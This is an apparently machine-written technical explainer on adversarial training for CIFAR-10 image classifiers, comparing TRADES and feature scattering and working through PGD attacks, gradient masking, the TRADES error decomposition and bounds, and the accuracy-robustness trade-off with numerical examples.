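# TRADES and feature scattering: two training objectives for adversarial robustness, compared under the same attacks

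## What problem do these defences address, and how is robustness measured?

TRADES and feature scattering are two methods for training image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not alter the answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced feature scattering. Each team tested its own model with a similar twenty-step search for damaging changes. Under these attacks, the TRADES model classified 56.6% of the test images correctly and the feature-scattering model 70.5%. When later tests used the same stronger attacks on both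 models, the TRADES model classified more images correctly.

### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that record how much red, green and blue each pixel contains. The classifier, here a neural network, turns that list into one raw score, called a logit, for each category. Its answer is the category with the highest logit. For example, if a network with three categories gives a photograph the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, its answer is cat.

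The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For the photograph, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can make these probabilities more or less extreme. This never changes which class is most probable, but it can make an attack fail.

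Training usually measures how wrong the network is with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true category. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If it shows a ship, the loss is 2.41. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

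Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For each category, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and adds up the results. If a faint change to the photograph swaps the cat and dog logits, the probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The divergence between the old list and the new one is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × (−1) + 0.090 × 0, or 0.42. Two identical lists have a divergence of zero. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a training method can use it to penalise a change of answer without knowing which answer was right.

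Label smoothing changes the network's training target. The ordinary target for a cat photograph is 1 for cat and 0 for the other two classes. With smoothing of 0.1, in one common convention, the target becomes 0.9 for cat and 0.05 for each of the others. The loss becomes an average of the three negative log probabilities, weighted by these targets. For the photograph above, it rises from 0.41 to 0.56. This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the smoothed target, so a network that gives cat 0.999 has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.9. Zhang and Wang use much stronger smoothing, of 0.5.

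### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the changed one, D is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. The budget must be small enough that the true category stays the same. For example, an image of a cat still shows a cat even if every pixel changes imperceptibly.

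TRADES and feature scattering mainly use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker can move a value of 100 to anywhere between 92 and 108, and can change every value in the image by that much at once. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.0314. The TRADES paper uses 0.031, which is about 7.9 steps on the 255 scale, slightly below the 8 used in the feature-scattering paper.

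This limit describes real attackers poorly, since they don't have to keep their changes small. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limit because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The test images come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images per category and 10,000 test images in total. The classifiers are mostly wide residual networks (WRNs), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input and the layers are several times wider than usual. TRADES uses WRN-34-10, which has 34 layers and a widening factor of 10, while feature scattering uses the shallower WRN-28-10.

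### How an attack searches

An attacker with full access to a network can reuse the machinery of training. In training, the gradient shows how to change the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

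Here x^t is the image after t steps, y the true label, L the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the step size α. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest edge of it. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" is a leftover from the usual practice of minimising.)

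A one-pixel image can illustrate the procedure. A classifier labels the pixel "dark" or "light", with a logit of 0 for dark and (x − 107)/4 for light, so it predicts light when x is above 107. The true label is dark, the original value is 100 and the budget is 8, so the attack can change the pixel to any value from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random value in this range, such as 101, where the loss is 0.20, and takes steps of 5.

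1. The loss rises as the pixel gets lighter, so the sign is +1 and the pixel moves to 106. That is inside the range. The loss is now 0.58, but the classifier still answers "dark".
2. The sign is again +1, and the pixel moves to 111. The projection pulls it back to 108, where the loss is 0.83 and the classifier answers "light". The attack has found an adversarial example.

PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. A white-box attack uses the network's own gradients. Without access to those gradients, a black-box attack relies either on submitting images and reading the network's outputs, or on perturbations computed on another network.

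### Training on attacked images

The standard defence puts such attacks into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization searches for the permitted perturbation δ that most increases the loss on an image. The outer minimization searches for weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over images and their labels. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of images, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, from a random start. This report calls the method plain adversarial training. It needs a large network.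 Mądry and colleagues found that when the network was too small, training against PGD could produce a classifier that gave every image the same label.

If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small enough, no permitted attack could succeed, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was good for the networks they examined, but it could not cover networks trained differently.

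### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a named attack, and the name matters. Mądry and colleagues reported these figures for a single CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8:

| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
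| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The rows show the same network under different attacks. If it had been tested only with the attack in the last row, it would have seemed almost immune.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because it produces an adversarial example. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or that the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases, so it can overstate the true figure but never understate it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that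 does. Checking every permitted image is infeasible, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each can change independently.

The gap between measured and true robustness can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. When they re-tested PixelDefend with a stronger attack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10%, while that of plain adversarial training barely moved from 47%. The original ranking of the two defences reflected the weakness of the earlier attack more than the robustness of either defence.

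### Gradient masking

An attack may be weak because it takes too few steps. It can also fail less obviously through gradient masking, where the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Random noise in the network, operations without usable gradients, and training itself can all cause masking, even if nobody intends it.

Rescaling the logits of the one-pixel classifier is enough to make PGD fail, even though the classifier remains just as vulnerable. If both logits are multiplied by 1,000, every answer stays the same and 108 is still an adversarial example. But at the starting point of 101, the logit for light is now −1,500, and the softmax probability of light is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the pixel stays at 101 however many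 steps are run.

This happens in real networks too. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced the AutoAttack test, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 PGD steps against a published CIFAR-10 model and found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of the model's decisions, was enough to give a much more accurate picture of its robustness.

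A black-box attack is immune to this trick because it doesn't use the network's gradients. Against the one-pixel classifier, it could test each whole number from 92 to 108, and the answer would change at the end. For full images, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which makes one copy of the image with a random pattern added and another with the same pattern subtracted, then compares the network's outputs to estimate a slope over a finite distance.

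This is why testers compare the two kinds of attack. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the most likely explanation is that the gradients pointed the wrong way. Carlini and colleagues call such a result strong evidence of gradient masking and recommend checking for it on individual images as well as on average. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large fall in accuracy under a stronger attack as a further sign. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five usual signs, including the black-box comparison, miss some cases, so their absence is not conclusive.

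### Where the defences part ways

The defences differ in how they choose perturbed images and what loss they then apply. Plain adversarial training picks the perturbed image that most raises the cross-entropy on the true label, then trains the network to lower that same cross-entropy. TRADES picks the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean original, and adds a penalty on that difference to the ordinary loss on the clean image. Feature scattering perturbs a whole batch together without using the labels, then uses them to compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

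## Why does TRADES split robust error into two parts?

A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already mislabel the original, or it may label the original correctly but change its answer somewhere within the perturbation budget. Plain adversarial training applies one loss to both kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues measure them separately so that training can give each its own weight.

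### The decomposition

Their theory covers two classes, with labels −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The product f(x)y is therefore positive when the answer matches the label y. The theory uses three probabilities, for an image X and label Y drawn at random from the whole population:

- **Natural error** is the probability that f(X)Y ≤ 0, so the classifier is wrong on the unmodified image. It equals one minus the clean accuracy.
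- **Robust error** is the probability that some image X′ within ε of X has f(X′)Y ≤ 0.
- **Boundary error** is the probability that f(X)Y > 0 but some X′ within ε of X has f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0. The classifier is right about X, but a permitted change takes the image to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, or across it.

These satisfy an exact identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

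Every natural error is also a robust error, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. In the remaining robust errors, f(X)Y is positive and f(X′)Y is zero or negative for some X′. Since Y² is 1, multiplying the two gives f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0, which is the condition for a boundary error. The same steps in reverse show that every boundary error is a robust error. No image can be both a natural and a boundary error, because a boundary error requires the classifier to be right about the original image. The probabilities of the two errors therefore add up to the probability of a robust error.

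Suppose the one-pixel classifier from the previous section, which labels values above 107 "light", is tested on four dark pixels with values 70, 90, 100 and 110, and four light ones with values 112, 130, 150 and 180. It mislabels only the 110, so its natural error is 1/8. With a budget of 8, an attacker can also move the 100 up to 108 and the 112 down to 104, which changes both predictions. The boundary error is therefore 2/8, and the robust error is 3/8.

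On real networks, the boundary error is often larger than the natural error. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the PGD-20 result implies a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

### An example in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The identity holds for every classifier, but it doesn't imply that lowering one error must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues show that such a trade-off can happen, using an example in which inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels alternate on intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs below 0.1 have the label −1, those between 0.1 and 0.2 have +1, and so on.

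The best ordinary classifier follows these labels exactly and makes no natural errors. But every input lies within 0.1 of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer. An attacker can't change the answer of a classifier that always answers +1, but that classifier is wrong on half of the inputs.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
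| Follows the labels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 here. If an input x has the label −1, then x + ε lies in the next interval and has the label +1. The classifier must answer −1 at x + ε to withstand every attack on x, because that point is within the attack budget, but it must answer +1 there to classify x + ε correctly. It therefore fails on at least one input of every such pair.

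The example depends on a budget large enough to change the true label, which breaks the rule that the budget must be too small to do so. When an attacker moves an input from 0.05 to 0.15, the correct label changes from −1 to +1, but the robust error still counts a classifier that follows this change as wrong.

### Replacing errors with losses

Each image contributes either 0 or 1 to the natural error and to the boundary error. A tiny change to the network's weights usually changes none of these values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker, so no known method does it efficiently.

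Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(α), which changes gradually with the product α = f(X)Y. The hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), is 0 at α = 2, 1 at α = 0, and 2 at α = −1. The logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^−α), is 0.18, 1 and 1.89 at the same points. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the logistic loss is the two-class version of cross-entropy.

A surrogate is useful only if lowering it leads to the right answers. Suppose that 80% of the images that look exactly like x have the label +1. If the classifier gives them the score α, the average hinge loss is 0.8 × max(1 − α, 0) + 0.2 × max(1 + α, 0). This is lowest at α = 1, where it equals 0.4. Among scores that are zero or negative, the lowest loss is 1, at α = 0, so such a score adds at least 0.6 to the loss. A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one label is more common than the other, the lowest loss among scores that are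 zero or have the wrong sign is higher than the lowest loss overall.

The ψ-transform measures how much higher. At the input above, choosing the less likely label raises the chance of error from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference θ of 0.6. For each θ, one can calculate how much surrogate loss such a mistake must add, and ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds this amount. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that

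$$\psi\left(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}\right) \le \mathcal{R}_{\phi}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\phi}$$

Here R_φ is the average surrogate loss, and an asterisk marks the lowest value that any classifier could reach. The inverse function ψ⁻¹ converts the gap between the loss and its minimum into an upper bound on the gap between the error and its minimum. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so if the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the error is at most 0.01 above its minimum. For the logistic loss, the same gap guarantees only that the error is within about 0.12 of its minimum.

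### Theorem 3.1: an upper bound on robust error

Zhang and colleagues combine this result with their identity. For any calibrated loss that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, any classifier, any distribution of data and any positive number λ, their Theorem 3.1 states:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} &\le \psi^{-1}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\phi}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\phi}\right) + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f) \\ &\le \psi^{-1}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\phi}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\phi}\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'}\, \phi\left(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\right)\end{aligned}$$

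The maximum is over all images X′ within ε of X. The upper line follows because robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, and ψ⁻¹ limits how far natural error can exceed its minimum.

The lower line replaces the boundary error, which is still a count, with an average loss. This takes two steps, and both can loosen the bound:

1. The boundary error includes only images that the classifier labels correctly. The proof drops this condition and counts every image within ε of the decision boundary. An image that the classifier mislabels near the boundary now counts twice, because the natural error already includes it.
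2. For each image near the boundary, some X′ makes f(X′)f(X) zero or negative. Dividing by λ doesn't change the sign, and the losses that Zhang and colleagues consider are all at least 1 at zero and below, so the loss is at least as large as the count. It can also be positive for images that are safely away from the boundary.

The new term doesn't involve the label Y, so TRADES can also apply its penalty to images without labels.

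### Theorem 3.2: what "tight" means

Zhang and colleagues call this bound tight on the strength of their Theorem 3.2. It applies to calibrated losses that approach zero as the product grows. For any θ between 0 and 1 and any positive number ξ, however small, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the robust error is exactly θ above the minimum natural error, and

$$\mathcal{R}_{\phi}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\phi} \le \psi\left(\theta - \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\left(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\right)\right) + \xi$$

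Theorem 3.1 shows that the left side is at least as large as the ψ term on the right. In this case the two therefore differ by at most ξ, and the bound is almost an equality. Subtracting a fixed amount from the bound would make it fail for some distribution.

This claim is about the worst case and doesn't establish how close the bound is for photographs or any other particular kind of data. The distribution in the proof has only two possible inputs, and the score is negative everywhere. The prediction therefore never changes, so there is no decision boundary and the boundary error is zero. The proof then makes λ so small that the penalty almost vanishes. All the robust error is natural error, so the proof shows that the ψ⁻¹ term can't be improved in general. It doesn't show that the penalty follows the boundary error closely when that error is above zero.

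Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on images of handwritten 1s and 3s from the MNIST dataset. They trained a small network with a budget of 0.1 and the hinge loss, for which ψ⁻¹ leaves its input unchanged. They estimated both sides of the bound on the test set, using 20 steps of PGD to approximate the exact maximum. For four values of λ from 2 to 5, the two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068.

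Zhang and colleagues describe these gaps as very small, which is true in absolute terms. But the robust error itself was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the quantity it was meant to estimate. The task was also very easy, since an ordinary network made no errors on it. We can infer little from this result about CIFAR-10, where TRADES fails on more than 40% of attacked images.

### Where the trained loss departs from the theory

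The theorems suggest training a classifier to minimise the following sum:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(f(X)Y\right) + \max_{X'}\, \phi\left(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\right)\right]$$

This objective differs from the bound because Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity, relying on λ to compensate approximately. The omission changes nothing for the hinge loss. It matters more for the cross-entropy loss, which they use on CIFAR-10, because a small excess loss can accompany a much larger excess error.

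The role of λ changes too. In Theorem 3.1, λ is inside the loss function, and the bound holds for any positive λ. In the version for images, 1/λ multiplies the whole penalty and becomes the weight β, which the experimenter has to choose because the theorem doesn't give a value for it.

Both theorems cover only two classes. With ten classes, the sign of a single score can't identify the class, so the training loss compares two lists of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues present this extension as a heuristic.

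PGD also replaces the exact maximum over X′. It can fall short of that maximum, so the computed penalty can be smaller than the boundary error it is supposed to limit, and a weak inner attack therefore removes the guarantee. The theorems also concern averages over the whole population, while training uses a finite set of images. Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples to future research.

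Later work found that far fewer surrogate losses are reliable under attack than in ordinary classification. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows that, for the worst-case loss that plain adversarial training minimises, no convex surrogate is reliable for every distribution. This rules out both the hinge loss and the cross-entropy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a case in which such losses fail. The inputs fill a ball of radius ε, and both labels are equally likely everywhere in it. The score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the worst-case loss approaches its minimum. Yet the robust error stays at 1, because an attacker can move any input to the centre or away from it, while a constant classifier would have a robust error of 1/2.

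Frank considers such distributions atypical, and these results don't directly cover the split loss of TRADES. But Theorem 3.1 doesn't guarantee that the classifier with the lowest TRADES loss is also the most robust. It only limits the robust error of whatever classifier training produces.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of an unavoidable conflict from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed another artificial distribution. In it, one feature matches the label except for occasional errors, and many others are each slightly informative, with an average of r for one class and −r for the other. A classifier has to use these weak features to be more accurate than the reliable feature alone. An attacker with a budget of 2r can shift all the weak features so that their averages match the wrong class.

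Image classes may not be arranged like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, among them TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, more than three times 2ε (0.062 for the budget of ε = 0.031). Classes in the other three collections were also more than 2ε apart, after the researchers removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

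They then proved that such separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier picks the class containing the possible image nearest to its input. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change of size ε changes each of these distances by at most ε. If ε is smaller than r, the image's own class is still the nearest, so the natural and robust errors are both zero. The proof does not apply to the alternating example, because the intervals touch and r is zero.

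The proof assumes that the classes are separated across the whole population, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible member of each class. In a training set, which contains only some of those members, the image closest to a new photograph of a cat could easily be a dog.

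A more recent result doesn't require separated classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundaries of the most robust and most accurate classifiers for two classes, with no restriction on the boundaries' shape. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the accurate classifier's boundary is smooth enough. The class frequencies must vary continuously, and one class must become steadily more likely on each side of the boundary.

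This result applies to a fixed distribution as the budget shrinks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' example uses new intervals for every ε. It doesn't determine the size of the trade-off at 8/255, because the constant depends on the data. The version for finite data also assumes a sample size on the order of 1/ε raised to a power of at least 1.5 times the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, taken literally, that number would have more than 6,900 digits. That many samples would guarantee the result, but fewer might be enough.

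These proofs suggest that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but don't show how to train one. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, a TRADES network correctly labelled 98.9% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 training images and about 91% of the attacked ones. On the test images, the figures were 84.5% and 48.6%. The network was therefore close to being both accurate and robust on the training images, but did not generalise well to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the test figures to 84.7% and 52.3%. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification (2024)* also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

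Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how a shortage of data can produce the conflict even when a perfect solution exists. In their simplest example, a model learns three numbers from data, and if several solutions fit, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the true values are 4, 0 and 1, and the only training example reveals the third. The model sets the other two to 0, so it is wrong by 4 on the first and right about the second. If a second example reveals only that the first two numbers add up to 4, the model sets both to 2 and is wrong by 2 on each. When predictions on the test inputs depend much more on the second number than on the first, the added example makes them worse, even though it was accurate. Perturbed training images can have the same effect. Enough data would determine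 every number and so remove the effect.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the cost of plain adversarial training in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second network trains robustly on these together with the original data. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this removes the conflict altogether. In practice they used 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

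| Training method | Clean accuracy, labelled data only | Clean accuracy, with unlabelled images | Robust accuracy, labelled data only | Robust accuracy, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, TRADES became both more accurate and more robust, so its result with labelled images alone was not the best possible compromise. Its clean accuracy was still 6.7 points below that of an ordinary network trained with the same extra images, but the gap had been 11.2 points without them. At least part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from limited data, though the experiment doesn't show whether more data would remove the rest.

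## How is a TRADES model trained, and what does its weight β change?

To train on more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace the two surrogate losses of their theory with quantities that compare lists of probabilities. If p(x) is the network's prediction for a clean image x with label y, the TRADES loss for that image is

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(p(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{x'}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

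TRADES trains a model to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over the training images. The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is β times the largest KL divergence between the model's prediction for the clean image and its prediction for any image within the perturbation budget.

In the TRADES paper, both terms are cross-entropies, and the second uses the clean prediction as its target. That cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the clean prediction, so the same x′ maximises both. Zhang and colleagues also allow the two predictions to be swapped, and Raghunathan and colleagues write the divergence with the perturbed prediction first. Either order penalises a difference between the two predictions, though the size of the penalty changes.

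### Algorithm 1, step by step

Zhang and colleagues set out the training procedure as their Algorithm 1. With their settings for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Start with a network whose weights are random or come from earlier training.
2. Read a batch of 128 training images.
3. Copy each image and add a little Gaussian noise to every value of the copy. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.
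4. Run PGD on the copies for ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, keeping the weights fixed. Each step aims to raise the KL divergence from the clean prediction, not the cross-entropy on the true label.
5. Calculate both terms of the loss, average them over the batch, and take one step on the weights with a learning rate (the multiplier on the gradient) of 0.1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training converges. The CIFAR-10 runs make 100 passes through the training set.

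Steps 3 and 4 are the inner attack. Its ten moves add up to 0.07 and the permitted range is 0.062 wide, so a value can cross from one edge to the other.

The noise in step 3 is necessary because the gradient is zero at the clean image, so an attack starting there would never move. KL divergence is never negative and is zero for identical predictions, which makes the clean image a minimum of the quantity that the attack tries to maximise. Plain adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of the cross-entropy on the true label is usually nonzero at the clean image.

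The one-pixel classifier from the first section shows what the noise does. It gives "light" a probability of 0.148 at the original pixel value of 100. The slope of the divergence is proportional to the probability of "light" at the perturbed value minus 0.148, so it is exactly zero at 100. If noise moves the pixel to 100.1, the slope becomes tiny but positive. The attack uses only the sign of the slope, so the pixel still moves by a full step. With steps of 5, it soon reaches 108, where the divergence is 0.37 and the classifier's answer has changed.

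If the noise moves the pixel to 99.9 instead, the slope is negative and the search ends at 92. The divergence there is only 0.16, and the classifier is more confident in the correct answer, "dark". The attack has found a local maximum and missed the adversarial example at the other end of the range. This can happen because KL divergence measures any change in the prediction, including a change towards the right answer.

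Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, includes the same search as a stand-alone attack.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image a probability of 0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for the other, and the inner attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or 1.46. The loss for plain adversarial training on the same perturbed image would be −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

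The table compares this case with three others:

| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Clean cross-entropy | KL divergence | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 | Plain adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
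| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.511 | 0.382 | 0.89 | 2.80 | 1.61 |

In the second row, the network is less confident about the clean image and no better on the perturbed one. This change cuts the loss from 1.46 to 0.49 when β = 6, but raises it slightly when β = 1. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by improving the perturbed prediction or by making the clean prediction less confident, and a large β makes the second option more effective at reducing the loss.

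The third row shows an image that the network mislabels with the same confidence before and after the attack. Its KL divergence is zero although the answer is wrong, because the image counts towards the natural part of robust error and not the boundary part. Only the clean cross-entropy pushes the network towards the right answer.

A large β can even work against the correction. Suppose that training corrects the clean prediction to 0.6 and 0.4, but the worst perturbed prediction remains at 0.2 and 0.8. As the last row shows, the loss then rises from 1.61 to 2.80 with β = 6 but falls to 0.89 with β = 1. With β = 6, correcting the clean prediction lowers the loss only if the predictions on nearby images improve too.

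### How later methods treat misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much such images matter. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, then selected the 13% of training images it still misclassified and an equally large set it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated one of the sets. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy, while doing the same to the correctly classified images had only a slight effect. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary adversarial loss helped for both sets, but more for the misclassified images.

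Their method, Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), uses this loss, where x′ is the perturbed image that most raises the cross-entropy on the true label:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\left(p(x'), y\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)$$

Here λ is a weight like β and is unrelated to the λ in the TRADES theory. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image, so the KL penalty mostly affects such images.

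With λ = 6, the image predicted as 0.9 and 0.1 when clean and 0.6 and 0.4 when perturbed has a MART loss of 1.16, while the image predicted as 0.2 and 0.8 throughout has a loss of 3.22. Their TRADES losses are almost equal, at 1.46 and 1.61. The misclassified image's KL term is still zero under MART, but MART applies the boosted cross-entropy to its perturbed copy with the true label, so training pushes the model to correct its predictions across the whole neighbourhood at once.

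With a WRN-34-10, Wang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 58.6% for MART and 56.4% for TRADES under PGD-20, using the best checkpoint from each training run. Both had a clean accuracy of 84.2%. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence in MART's inner attack gave no benefit, which suggests that the training loss mattered more here than the inner attack.

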